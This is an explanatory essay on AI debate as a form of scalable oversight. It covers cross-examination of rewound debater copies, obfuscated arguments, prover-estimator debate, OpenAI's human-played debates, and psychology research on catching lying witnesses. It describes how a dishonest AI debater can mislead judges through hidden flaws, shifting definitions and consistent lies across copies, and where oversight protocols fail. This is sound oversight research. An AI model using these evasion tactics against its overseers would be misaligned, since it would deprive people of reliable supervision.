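When the overseer questions isolated copies of the dishonest debater, each copy sincerely answers that every step is 99% likely to be right, so no two copies contradict each other. Neither rewinding the debater nor telling a copy to attack the argument helps, because the debater never knew where the flaw was. If the overseer insists that ten copies each name the faulty step, they can only guess, and checking ten different guesses gives the judge the same 10% chance of finding the flaw as checking ten steps at random. A reader noticed this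 pattern in one of the physics arguments, about a ball attached to a pole. The honest debater had assigned every part the same probability of being wrong, as someone would who knew only that the conclusion was false.

Barnes and Christiano's protocol already scored such probabilities by how much evidence the outcome gave for one debater over the other. If the judge had instead preferred whoever was closer to the truth on a step, a liar who claimed 99.99% would have beaten an honest debater who said 98% in 98 cases out of 100. In the 100-step example, suppose the liar claims 99.99% for a step, the honest debater says 99%, and the score is the natural logarithm of the ratio between their probabilities. The liar gains 0.01 when the step is right and loses 4.6 when it is wrong. The honest debater comes out ahead on average, but only because of the one check in a hundred that falls on the flawed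 step. With a million steps, training would have to run about a million debates for each such check. This is why Barnes and Christiano thought that the arguments debate can verify may have to be small compared with the computation used in training.

### Adding up the doubts

If each copy of the debater gives a step a 1% chance of being wrong, their doubts over 100 steps add up to 1, which is the expected number of flawed steps. A debater that knows its conclusion is false must expect at least one flaw, so its doubts should total at least 1, while an argument that justifies 95% confidence can have a total of just 0.05. An overseer could therefore ask isolated copies about every step, add up their doubts, and reject arguments with a high total without locating any error.

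A low total would be good evidence for an argument, provided the doubts were accurate, because the chance of at least one flaw can't exceed the expected number of flaws. A high total is harder to interpret. The same 99% for every step is compatible with very different chances that the argument as a whole is sound:

| How the possible errors are related | Total doubt | Chance that all 100 steps are right |
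|---|---|---|
| Exactly one step is wrong | 1 | 0% |
| Each step may fail independently | 1 | 37% |
| All steps depend on one assumption with a 1% chance of being false | 1 | 99% |

The overseer can distinguish these cases by asking how likely each step is to be right if all the earlier ones are. Barnes and Christiano's protocol already used conditional answers of this kind. If a sincere debater knows that exactly one of 100 steps is wrong and considers each equally likely to be the wrong one, its doubt rises from 1% at the first step to 10% at the ninety-first. It reaches 100% at the last step, because the other 99 are right by assumption.

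The test also requires very precise probabilities. A total doubt of 0.05 over 100 steps means an average confidence of 99.95% in each, so the overseer has to distinguish 99.95% from 99%. An honest but cautious debater that says 99% about every step of a sound proof would fail, and a model that answers in whole percentages couldn't express the difference. To check whether a debater's figures are this accurate, the overseer would need a large set of similar steps with known answers. Out of 1,000 steps, about ten would be wrong if 99% were accurate, and usually none or one if 99.95% were. Asking many copies a yes-or-no question wouldn't help, because a model that thinks a step is 99% likely to be right may answer "right" every time.

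Precise figures are useless unless the copies also answer sincerely when they are not arguing. A dishonest debater can report 99.99% confidence in every step, and its copies can agree on that figure as easily as on the true one. If the overseer could get sincere answers, it could ask a copy whether the conclusion was true. Showing each copy a single step and hiding the conclusion would leave it no side to defend, but its doubt may then fall to the level it would have for a sound argument. The 1% doubt may come entirely from knowing that the conclusion is false, and a copy that sees only an ordinary-looking step has no reason to suspect it more than any other.

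Figures from the physics work suggest that the required precision is beyond most judges. Barnes and Christiano partly expanded two honest arguments into trees of smaller claims. Each tree had around 30 claims when it was less than half complete. At the end points, where the judge would decide, the debaters' largest disagreement was over a claim to which the honest debater gave a probability of about 100% and the dishonest debater 96%. If such a claim is right, it favours the honest debater by a ratio of only 1 to 0.96, and it would take 17 of them to double the odds in that debater's favour. A judge who misjudged one claim in twenty would be wrong more often than the dishonest debater said such a claim would be. Barnes and Christiano noted that the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

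### A changing position, a hidden belief and an undiscovered error

An overseer may question a debater to expose a changing position, a belief the debater is hiding, or an error nobody has found. Cross-examination is well suited to exposing a changing position, as in the argument about primes "between" two numbers.

A hidden belief is harder to expose, because a debater can lie consistently. A debater that wrote a piece of code may know that a function fails on an empty list, and every copy of that debater may deny it. But the information is still in the model, so a different context might bring it out. The opponent may also already know about the flaw. When a reader asked what happens if only one debater knows where the flaw is, Irving replied that the theory assumes debaters with the same knowledge, and that a debater should not be able to hide things from a similar model that can see its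 thoughts or its context. He did not expect this to hold against a stronger or very different model.

If neither debater has found an error, no copy of either can tell the judge where it is. More questions can help only if they lead someone to do more work, such as running a test or trying another method of proof. In an obfuscated argument, the dishonest debater hides its knowledge that the conclusion is false, but it doesn't know where the argument fails. If one of its copies admitted that the conclusion was false, the judge could reject the argument without finding the error. Without that admission, the judge has only the opponent's claim that the argument is flawed, which a dishonest opponent could also make against a sound argument.

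### Making the debater find the error in the doubts

In prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2025, the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. The prover splits its claim into smaller claims, and the estimator gives a probability that each is true. The prover must then choose a probability it thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. If it is right about the direction, it earns a reward in proportion to the error.

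In the 100-step example, the estimator gives every step a 99% chance of being right. If the prover says that this is too low for some step, it gains 0.01 in the 99 cases out of 100 where the step is right and loses 0.99 in the other case, so on average it gains nothing. The estimator's doubts serve the same purpose as the summed doubts of the copies, but the judge doesn't have to trust that anyone is sincere, because if the estimator invents unreasonable doubts, the prover can gain by challenging them. The protocol also uses an isolated copy of the prover in the last round, which has to produce the relevant piece of its underlying proof with no other debate text in its context, so it can't adapt the proof to the path the debate has taken.

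Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that for any prover, there is an estimator that keeps a dishonest prover's average reward low with a limited amount of extra computation. But the proof's method of constructing this estimator requires knowing the correct answers. The extra computation also includes a factor of 2³ᵠ, where q is the number of smaller claims in each round. This factor exceeds a billion when q = 10, so the prover would have to split a long argument into small groups of claims over several rounds.

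An honest prover also needs a stable argument, in which small errors in the smaller claims have only a small effect on the conclusion. Under the definition as corrected in July 2026, an argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion switches between true and false with probability at most ρε whenever each smaller claim does so with probability at most ε. (The original definition used conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem.) Suppose a drug works if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. To reverse the majority, a critic has to overturn a sixth of all the studies, which is a quarter of the favourable ones, so ρ is 4. In the 100-step argument, making one randomly chosen step wrong gives each step only a 1% chance of being wrong but always defeats the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

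The protocol rejects unstable arguments, even correct ones. A dishonest prover therefore gains nothing from instability, but an honest one may be unable to defend a true answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* describes this as returning no answer, which is safe but not very useful if it happens often. In her comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's account, Barnes objected that stability rules out any argument in which errors accumulate, including proofs that need every step. She also objected that the protocol does not solve the examples in the 2020 post. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest having a computer check mathematical claims and using prover-estimator debate for claims supported by many separate pieces of evidence.

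Barnes also hoped for a protocol that could tell whether the debaters would notice a flaw if there were one. They probably would in the case of a correct proof about a primality test, but not in the case of a claim about the factors of RSA-2048. An overseer who controls the debaters' contexts could test this by planting an error in a copy of the argument and asking isolated copies of the debaters to find it. If they missed it, their failure to find errors in the original would mean little. Even if they found it, planted errors might be easier to find than natural ones.

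A newer paper, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), proves a limit on what any such questioning can achieve. It considers a checker who sees the whole argument, has an honest debater's help, and may talk to the dishonest debater as much as it likes, but can learn whether a step is right only by asking for a human judgement. For an argument like the 100-step example, if the checker asks for m judgements, its probability of accepting a sound argument and its probability of accepting some flawed version of it differ by at most m/100. The checker therefore needs at least 90 judgements to give the right verdict at least 95% of the time in both cases. Questioning separate copies would not avoid this limit, because the proof assumes that the debater behaves the same way whether or not the flaw exists, and its copies would do the same. The proof would not apply if the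 debater sincerely admitted that its conclusion was false, or if the checker could test steps without asking people.

Li and colleagues also give a protocol that is as efficient as possible under these conditions, up to a constant factor at fixed reliability. The second debater picks a smaller claim at random, favoring claims that matter more to the conclusion, instead of estimating probabilities. In the drug example, if the prover is lying, the second debater has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking a false claim. If the argument is too sensitive to single errors, the prover loses at once. The protocol's guarantee applies to each question, whereas the guarantee against a dishonest prover in prover-estimator debate applies only on average. However, the new protocol accepts exactly the same class of stable arguments.

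The first attempt to train language models with prover-estimator debate did not succeed. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) had Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters debate reading-comprehension questions about long passages. Stronger models decided whether the final claims were true. The estimator was trained to give accurate probabilities and the prover to earn rewards. The small estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and training barely changed the prover. In a sample debate, the prover's smaller claims drifted away from the claim they were meant to support, and the estimator gave each a probability near 50%.

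Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what training teaches a model, and argue that small models alone don't explain the failure. Their experiment can't separate these causes, since the models were small, the debates were shallow and the verdicts used for training were noisy. They say the result does not refute the theory. They did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws or measure obfuscation. An estimator that is right 60% of the time is also very far from being able to distinguish 99% from 99.95%.

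## Cross-examination in debates between people

The OpenAI team developed cross-examination by having people play the debaters. Barnes and colleagues compared supervising a very capable AI system to paying a physicist according to how good their answers look to a layperson, which rewards lazy or wrong answers. If a set of debate rules rewarded human experts for honesty, similar rules might work for training machines. But the team couldn't rewind a person, so it had to find substitutes for the copies its rules required.

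### Physics puzzles and lay judges

Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful understanding of concepts but little mathematics. In one, a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts, and the reader must work out whether the water level falls, stays the same or rises. The judges, unlike the debaters, did not understand the physics. The team wanted judges to choose correctly more than 90% of the time, with at most ten minutes to read the debate and decide.

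The team looked for puzzles that attentive judges often got wrong but that the debaters could explain. It had trouble with a question about slinkies because, although videos showed what happens, nobody on the team could easily find a convincing explanation of why.

Finding good judges was also difficult. The first came from Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and tended to rush. By the end of 2020, Barnes and Christiano were screening judges with a short test. They wanted judges who could follow an argument but still needed the debate, so they accepted people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong. They also added a "question-definer" to stop debaters from quarrelling over the wording of a puzzle. This person knew no more physics than a judge and explained what the puzzle meant without seeing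 the debate.

### Why the early formats failed

In the first debates, the two sides took turns writing statements of up to 350 characters in whatever form they liked. The honest debater was supposed to narrow the dispute to the flaw in the other side's argument, but the dishonest debater could usually avoid this. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. To avoid answering, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand the word "varying" and added a question of their own. Judges lost track of which objections the debaters had answered.

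Dishonest debaters also controlled how the debate was framed. They would break the problem down in a misleading way, then make claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters seemed to do worse when they spent the debate attacking this framing than when they presented a separate case. Even very smart and motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on a debate, did not reach reliable verdicts.

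In a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan for the podcast AXRP, Barnes described a problem more basic than poor reading. A layperson who hears two physicists accuse each other of a mistake cannot tell which accusation to pursue, but the physicists can. The rules should therefore let the physicists choose.

The team therefore gave debates a fixed structure. In each round, both debaters wrote an argument at the same time, making two to four claims in no more than 250 characters total, and then wrote objections to each other's arguments. A debater could accept an objection or challenge it. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, and the team let the dishonest debater choose which one to make the test harder. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

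This structure made it harder to change the subject, but it left more room for ambiguity. A claim separated from the argument around it is easier to reinterpret, and 250 characters are too few to define a concept that is new to the judge. The judge couldn't just rule against vague claims, because the honest debater had the same limit and was vague too.

Barnes told Filan that she first wanted debaters to write down beforehand every claim they might need. She gave up on this because an opponent could take the argument in too many directions. Christiano mentioned the problem to Chelsea Voss, who suggested asking the question to a version of the debater that lacked the later knowledge.

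Under the resulting rule, a debater can use a turn to cross-examine instead of argue. They choose an earlier claim, objection or cross-examination answer and write a question about it. The question goes to a copy of whoever wrote that text, as they were immediately after writing it. The question and the answer can each be at most 200 characters. The questioner can ask perhaps ten times and choose which answer to show the judge.

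### The iceberg's displacement

The ambiguity that led to this rule came up in a debate about an iceberg with a large air bubble, floating in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

An example shows why this sounds right. Suppose the ice weighs 920 grams and has a volume of 1,000 cubic centimetres, and the bubble adds 200 cubic centimetres, all below the waterline. A floating object displaces its own weight of water, and the air weighs almost nothing, so the iceberg displaces 920 cubic centimetres of water both before the air escapes and after water fills the hole.

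| Volume below the waterline (cm³) | Before the air escapes | After |
|---|---|---|
| Ice | 720 | 920 |
| Air | 200 | 0 |
| Ice and air together | 920 | 920 |

The ice sinks lower, and the volume of ice under water rises by 200 cubic centimetres. But the total displacement doesn't change, so the water level stays the same. The dishonest debater says that "the iceberg" means the ice if the honest debater disputes that the displacement increases, and the ice and the air if the honest debater disputes that the water spills over.

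Without cross-examination, the honest debater could try to explain the switch to the judge. Barnes and colleagues report that this did not work reliably, and their sample explanation takes about 220 characters, nearly the whole allowance for an argument. With cross-examination, the honest debater asks a copy of the opponent whether the iceberg's displacement means the volume of ice and air below the waterline or only the volume of ice.

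If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater accepts that the ice's displacement increases but disputes the conclusion. Water spills over only if the total displacement rises, and a larger volume of submerged ice doesn't show that it does.

If the copy usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the earlier claim that the iceberg sinks and displaces more. The air has escaped, so it doesn't sink lower in the water, and the total remains 920.

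The copy might also refuse to answer or say that neither description is right. The honest debater can then rephrase the question to address the complaint, and quote the refusal only if that fails. Barnes and colleagues hoped this would be enough, but they were less sure of it than of the other two replies.

One answer doesn't remove all the ambiguity. "The displacement due to the ice" could mean the volume of ice under water, which is 720 cubic centimetres at the start, or the volume of water that the ice's weight pushes aside, which is 920 cubic centimetres. "Weight" could also mean either the iceberg's mass times gravity or the force with which it presses down, which is slightly smaller because the air buoys it up. The honest debater has to know which of these distinctions the opponent is relying on before they can ask about it.

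### Substitutes for copying a person

Barnes and colleagues proposed two ways to give people the same incentives as debaters who can be copied. One is good-faith backtracking, in which debaters tell each other in advance how they intend to answer questions about their terms. If one later gives an answer the other did not expect, the debate returns to the round where the term appeared. The debater who used the term confirms its meaning, and both debaters replay the debate from there. Suppose the honest debater expected "the iceberg" to mean only the ice, and so attacked the claim that water spills over. If the opponent now says that the term includes the air, the honest debater can go back and attack the claim about sinking instead.

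Once a debate runs to the end without backtracking, each side has correctly predicted every answer it wanted to use. This has the same effect as both sides committing to those answers at the start. But a debater who expects to lose could force one replay after another, so the method needs cooperative players. Backtracking also doesn't erase memories, so the debater who confirms a meaning already knows where the argument led. The method is fair only because the opponent can now respond to that meaning.

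The other method uses teams of two. Debaters A and B have partners, A* and B*, who leave the room during the debate. As they debate, A and B also write notes explaining what they mean, and the judge can't see these notes. If A suspects that B has adjusted an answer to suit the later argument, A can issue a challenge. B* then reads the debate and notes up to that answer and answers the same question. A* reads the whole debate, sees both answers without names, and guesses which one came from B*. If A* guesses right, A's team wins. When B has been adjusting answers, B* should often give a noticeably different answer, so A* should guess right more than half the time.

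The team had not tested this version when it published the rules, and readers soon found problems. A* has a 50% chance of guessing right even if the answers are equally good. A team with a 20% chance of winning the debate should therefore issue a challenge at once, even if a wrong guess means losing. A challenge also leaks information, because it lets A* read the whole debate and bring a fresh mind to A's difficulties. Limiting each debate to one challenge would not help, since a dishonest team could use the challenge early to stop the honest team from using it. Another reader pointed out that B* might predict how the debate would go and give the answer that B would later need. A rewound model could also try this.

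One reader suggested dropping A* and using yes-or-no questions, with A winning if B and B* disagree. This removes the even chance from blind guessing, but A could ask something so obscure that two honest partners would answer differently. A dishonest pair could also agree to always answer "yes". To prevent that, another reader proposed reversing the question at random, so B might be asked whether an animal is a dog and B* whether it is not a dog. Partners who always said "yes" would then contradict each other. But many useful questions, such as an open question about what a phrase means, can't be reversed so neatly.

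By December 2020, Barnes and Christiano had described a simpler version in which the partner reads the debate up to the original statement and answers the cross-examination questions directly. Nobody has to guess who wrote which answer, and debaters have a reason to leave clear notes. But the partner is still a different person, who may understand the physics differently or miss something the debater meant but did not write down. A contradiction between them could therefore come from poor notes.

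### Evidence from the OpenAI debates

Barnes and colleagues wrote that cross-examination "seems to help in practice" and that it looked promising in several examples. Neither their write-up nor the December update reports how often judges decided correctly, or compares debates with and without cross-examination.

The team originally planned statistical comparisons of judges' accuracy after a debate with their accuracy before seeing any information, and with their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer. It replaced these comparisons with the 90% target because it wanted honesty to have an obvious advantage and because the target was quicker to check. This was a sensible way to find and repair faults in a protocol, but it can't show how much any one repair contributed, because the structure of the debates, the choice of judges and the rules for questioning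 all changed over the same period. Most participants in 2019 were also members of the team or worked closely with it, so they knew which rule they were testing.

Barnes told Filan that "experiments" was "a slightly strong word" for this work. She played both sides in one debate, about water squirting from pipes. A person playing both sides knows how the opponent will answer, but can't forget the reason for each question when answering it.

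In August 2020, Barnes advertised for outsiders to try to beat the protocol. OpenAI offered $30 an hour to people willing to train as honest debaters for at least five hours a week over two months or more. It also looked for people very good at argument and deception to play against them. The questions now included probability puzzles as well as physics, and judges had five minutes for the final round. If a small pilot revealed no faults in the debate rules, the team planned to bring in more people or offer prizes for dishonest wins.

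By December, the researchers had moved on from ambiguity to obfuscated arguments, which is weak evidence that cross-examination worked. But a dishonest debater with a reliable new strategy has little reason to use the old one, so ambiguity might have become less common even if cross-examination did little to stop it.

A proper test would use the same questions and debaters in two conditions. In both, a debater could ask the opponent what a phrase meant, but the person answering would have seen the later argument in one condition and not in the other. If cross-examination raised judges' accuracy from 80% to 90%, researchers would need about 200 debates in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. However, *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that accuracy is a poor guide to whether a protocol helps alignment,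 and proposes a measure based on the difference between agents' scores. Researchers might then ask how much more reward an honest debater gets than a dishonest one, since training responds to those rewards.

### Judges who question debaters with full memories

A later study, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), did include a comparison condition, though not one that tests rewinding. People debated reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters had read the story, which averaged about 28,000 characters, and the judge had not. Each question had one correct and one incorrect answer, and each debater had to defend one of them. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine.

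After each round, the judge could question the debaters, ask for evidence and state how likely each answer was to be right. The judge also decided when to stop, and lost a little of their score for every extra round. The 19 participants included 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team. The comparison condition was consultancy, in which the judge questioned a single expert who had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer.

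| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 154 | 96 |
| Correct verdicts | 84% | 74% |
| Average number of rounds | 2.7 | 4.0 |

If debate and consultancy were equally good, chance would produce a difference in accuracy this large about 4% of the time. The researchers started the consultancies in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the mix of participants changed over that period. The difference was still barely significant when they adjusted for who was judging. They estimated that an ideal judge would score about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers marked as correct.

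Since judges could ask questions in both conditions, the ten-point difference comes from adding an opponent. In pilot debates where judges couldn't intervene, participants got confused and often stopped too early, but Michael and colleagues give no accuracy figures for these. Two earlier studies by Parrish and colleagues found no significant benefit from debates of one or two turns on questions from the same collection. Their judges could not question the debaters, but the debates were also shorter and judges could skim the story for 90 seconds, so these differences may explain the result instead.

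The consultancies do show how little a judge may learn by questioning one person who wants to deceive. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get important evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In feedback sessions, participants noted that a dishonest consultant who is asked for evidence for the other side can say the story contains none. Rewinding would probably not have prevented this lie, because the consultant knows from the beginning which answer to defend, and an earlier copy would have the same reason to hide the evidence. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote that evidence to the judge.

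Cross-examination would also have had few errors to correct in these debates. Judges got about 24 of the 154 wrong, and Michael and colleagues recorded one or more causes for each. In 46% of these cases the honest debater did not use important evidence, and in 38% the judge missed a clear argument. Only 8%, or about two debates, involved a question that depended on slight differences in meaning. Quotations probably helped, because both sides could point to words in the story that neither could change, whereas the disputed words in the iceberg debate were the dishonest debater's own.

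In another 8% of the wrong verdicts, the honest debater had said something false and the opponent had exposed it. Under the OpenAI rules, judges had to assume that one debater never lies, so anyone caught lying should lose. Michael and colleagues let judges decide how much a false statement mattered, partly because their honest debaters sometimes misread the story. Judges still usually decided against a debater caught in an obvious lie.

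The study cannot show whether rewinding would help, because every debater answered with the whole exchange in view. Its debates were also short, so a copy of a debater taken after the first of two or three rounds would have missed very little. Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem, but they suggest watching for them in debates on harder questions.

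## What research on human witnesses says about contradiction and lying

Judges and detectives question witnesses separately because liars who cannot confer must each invent an answer to any question they did not expect, and those answers may conflict. Psychologists have tested how well this works on people, who rehearse, forget and get tired in ways that copies of a model do not.

### Separate questioning in court

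The oldest familiar example is the story of Susanna, a Greek addition to the Book of Daniel. Two elders threaten to accuse Susanna of adultery unless she sleeps with them. When she refuses, they testify that they saw her with a young man under a tree, and the court condemns her to death. Daniel separates the elders and asks each what kind of tree it was. One says a mastic and the other says an evergreen oak, and the people execute the elders instead of Susanna.

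The elders agreed on the adultery but named different trees when Daniel asked where they had seen it. The question works because there are many kinds of tree. If the garden had contained only two kinds, liars guessing at random would have matched half the time. The test also assumes that honest witnesses would have agreed, but two who knew little about trees might not have.

Under Rule 615 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a US federal judge must keep witnesses out of the courtroom if either side asks, so that they cannot hear each other testify, according to the text in DRI's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023). An excluded witness could still read the testimony on a phone, so since December 2023 the rule has expressly allowed the judge to forbid people to pass testimony on, as the version in Counsel Stack's *Federal Rules of Evidence* shows. The judge can't use this rule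 to exclude a defendant, who may hear every other witness before testifying. An AI debater is also a party to its own dispute, but the overseer can question a copy that hasn't heard any of the other testimony.

Rule 613 covers witnesses who have previously given a different account. A lawyer may ask about the earlier statement without first showing it to the witness. An amendment listed for December 2024 in Carolina Academic Press' *2023-24 Supplement to Evidence* (2023) normally requires the lawyer to let the witness explain or deny the statement before introducing other evidence of it. The explanation may remove the conflict, for example if the witness was talking about two different cars. An overseer could give a debater the same chance to explain when one of its copies contradicts it.

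### Why rehearsed liars agree

*Does testimonial inconsistency indicate memory inaccuracy and deception?* (Fisher, Vrij and Leins, 2013) reports that inconsistency is the reason people most often give for disbelieving someone. US judges instruct juries to consider inconsistency, according to *Seeing and Believing*, an In-Mind article on myths about eyewitnesses.

In 2003, Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson compared ten honest pairs with ten pairs who had made up an alibi, and questioned each person twice. Members of lying pairs agreed with each other more than members of honest pairs did. Individual liars were as consistent between interviews as honest people, but added fewer new details the second time.

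The researchers propose that liars repeat a prepared story, while honest people reconstruct what happened each time they are asked. Reconstruction adds, drops and alters details, so an honest person's account changes between tellings and differs from other honest people's accounts.

Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2010), in *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers*, studied how pairs prepare. Twenty honest pairs had lunch together in a restaurant. Twenty lying pairs took two £5 notes from a purse and had to pretend they had been at such a lunch. The pairs had ten minutes alone together before separate interviews, although some came back a week later instead. Anyone the interviewer believed would earn £10.

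Sixty-five percent of the liars planned a strategy, compared with 30% of the honest people, most of whom thought planning was unnecessary. Of the 26 liars who planned, 11 mentioned matching their stories, eight had agreed on what they ate and drank, and only three had discussed where they sat. Four had decided to be vague, which leaves less to contradict.

People who watch such interviews have trouble telling lying pairs from truthful ones. Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson asked 120 students to judge pairs of suspects. The students most often justified their verdicts by how well a pair's statements agreed, but neither this nor any other cue helped them much. Students who had many statements did no better than those who had only a few. Vernham, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2016), in *Detecting Deception within Small Groups*, report accuracy of 52.5% to 70% for adults and 62.5% for children when groups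 are judged by their consistency. Guessing would give 50%. A judge who hears more copies of a debater repeat an answer may likewise learn very little if the debater was prepared for the question.

### Questions that liars did not prepare for

Few of the liars had planned their seating, which explains why unexpected questions can work. *Outsmarting the Liars*, by Vrij, Granhag and colleagues, summarises a 2009 experiment that used the same restaurant alibi. Interviewers first asked expected questions about what the pair had done there. They then asked where the nearest diners had sat and who had finished eating first, and had each person sketch the room. Comparing the two members' answers to the expected questions identified lying pairs no better than chance, but comparing their answers about the room, or their sketches, correctly classified up to 80% of pairs.

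Half the pairs in this experiment were lying, which is far from true in most investigations. If the test were 80% accurate for both lying and honest pairs, and only one pair in ten was lying, 31% of the pairs that failed would be liars. This is less of a problem in a debate with assigned sides, because the judge knows that exactly one debater is defending the worse answer and can ask both similar questions.

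Unexpected questions are less useful to an interviewer who must judge one person on the spot. Parkhouse and Ormerod (2018), in *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews*, had 60 students run an errand across a university campus and 60 others pretend that they had. Ten interviewers, who didn't know which students were lying, each questioned 12 people. Every interview began with five general questions and ended with five more of one type.

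| Last five questions | Honest people judged honest | Liars judged to be lying | All verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 75% | 20% | 48% |
| How they planned the errand | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Details of space and time | 75% | 55% | 65% |

Overall, 54% of verdicts were correct, which is not significantly better than guessing. For questions about space and time, 65% were correct, which came close to significance, but that is only 26 verdicts out of 40. Honest people also found these questions harder than the general ones. Other people who later read the transcripts judged more accurately when the questions had been unexpected.

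Parkhouse and Ormerod also describe a dispute over a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. It found 71% accuracy for interviews designed to make lying mentally harder, including those with unexpected questions, and 56% for ordinary interviews. Levine and colleagues objected that it combined people's verdicts with statistical classifications based on coded transcripts. When they separated the two, the statistical methods were 78% accurate and people only 62%. Even transcripts do not always show a difference. In *Detecting false intentions using unanticipated questions*, liars and honest people gave equally plausible and detailed answers about a task they were planning to do on a computer.

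The best results therefore come from comparing recorded answers afterwards, which is easy in an AI debate because every answer is already in writing. Surprise also helps when interviewers question one person twice. In *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception*, liars contradicted themselves more than honest people when researchers asked about specific details, discouraged them from pausing to think, and held an unannounced second interview after a long gap.

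An investigator can also hold back evidence until the suspect has given an account. Suppose a camera filmed a suspect's car on Sunday. The investigator asks what the suspect did that day, then whether anyone drove the car, and mentions the film only after hearing both answers. An innocent driver will probably mention the drive, but a guilty one may deny it and so contradict the film. In an experiment that Vrij, Granhag and colleagues describe, interviewers trained in this method judged 85.4% of suspects correctly, compared with 56.1% for untrained interviewers.

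A human investigator who mentions the film too early loses this opportunity, because the suspect will fit any later answer to it. An overseer can rewind a debater to before the evidence came up and ask the question there. But the method needs evidence from outside the debater, such as a test result or a passage in a document. Without it, the overseer can only compare the debater's answers with each other.

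Investigators can also do something roughly like changing a debater's context, by asking people to argue for an opinion they claim to hold and then against it. People usually find more to say for what they believe, so someone who says much more in favour is probably sincere. In another experiment in *Outsmarting the Liars*, comparing the two answers correctly identified 75% of honest people and 78% of liars. An overseer could ask a debater's copies to argue each side, but if a model writes equally long cases for any position, comparing their lengths wouldn't show what it believed.

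### What a contradiction shows about the rest of a story

If a witness says in March that a car was red and in June that it was blue, at least one answer is wrong. Research gives only limited support for doubting everything else the witness said, which is what a lawyer will usually want the jury to do. *Beliefs and Data on the Relationship between Consistency and Accuracy* (1999) compared witnesses' accounts from two interviews and found that consistency about one part of an event did not predict accuracy about other parts, or overall. But the total number of contradictions and the overall agreement between interviews did help predict overall accuracy.

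The kind of inconsistency also matters. An honest witness may forget a detail or recall a new one without contradicting anything, and a different question may bring out a different memory. According to CREST's *When does inconsistency matter*, a guide for interviewers that refers readers to a 2009 chapter by Fisher, Brewer and Mitchell, only some types of inconsistency make a memory error more likely. A judge in an AI debate who finds a contradiction about one function in a program therefore has good reason to distrust the debater's claims about that function, but less reason to distrust its other claims.

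Questioning can also create contradictions. In court, cross-examination is questioning by the opposing lawyer, usually of a witness who remembers all the earlier testimony. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's reports of neutral and transgressive events*, Fogliati and Bussey trace the belief that it promotes truthful testimony to the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. The lawyer often presses for a particular answer. *Disorder in the courtroom* (2016), a review of research on child witnesses, quotes a question from a real trial: "It would have been pretty dark, was it?"

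In 2003, Zajac and Hayne reported that children abandoned correct answers under this kind of questioning. In a later experiment, five- and six-year-olds visited a police station and answered neutral questions about it within three days. An interviewer then tried to persuade them to change their answers, a few days later or after eight months. Accuracy fell significantly in both groups, so fading memory can't be the whole explanation.

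Pressure can still expose a lie. In *The effects of cross-examination on children's coached reports*, researchers coached some children to report wrongdoing they had not seen and others to deny wrongdoing they had seen. When children had lied, cross-examination got the truth from them more often than repeating the original neutral questions did. But it also led uncoached children to withdraw true accusations.

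Rewinding would not have protected these children, because the pressure came from the question itself. A leading question could also draw a false contradiction from a rewound copy. An overseer can check for this by asking other copies a neutral version of the question.

### Accomplices and copies

Isolated copies start from identical text, so the differences in memory that made honest pairs less consistent than liars should disappear. Questioning one copy also does not tire another or change its memory. A surprising question stays surprising because one copy cannot warn the next about it, as a human liar could warn an accomplice about the seating question after an interview.

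Training can weaken this advantage, because a debater that has faced similar questions in thousands of training debates may learn answers that its copies will repeat. Human groups also rehearse answers, on a smaller scale. Vernham and colleagues describe an al-Qaeda manual, found in Manchester in 2000, whose writers told members to practise answers to expected questions and keep to the cover story even when shown evidence against it.

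Copies are also more likely than people to invent the same answer. If the two elders had each made up a tree by choosing at random from ten kinds, they would have matched one time in ten. If two copies of a model each have a 90% chance of saying "oak", they will match at least 81% of the time without communicating. Two people might also both think of an oak, but they can't rely on it because their memories and habits differ. Two people inventing a restaurant will probably sketch different rooms, while copies of a model start with the same idea of what a restaurant looks like.

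The overseer can compensate by asking for more details. If two copies invented 20 details and had an independent 81% chance of matching on each one, they would match on all 20 only 1.5% of the time. In practice, one detail often follows from another, so the copies would match on all 20 more often. Copies of an honest debater will also give conflicting answers if they have to guess at details they don't know.

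The restaurant experiment also differs from most debates because its honest pairs had a shared event to remember. They agreed about the room because they had both sat in it, while the liars had not. Copies of a debater arguing about physics have no shared event to recall, whichever side they are on. They agree if they reason in the same way, even from a false premise. The experiment is closer to a debate about something the debater claims to have examined, such as a long document, which the overseer can remove from the copies' contexts before asking for details. Even then, an honest copy could answer only if the remaining text contained enough information.

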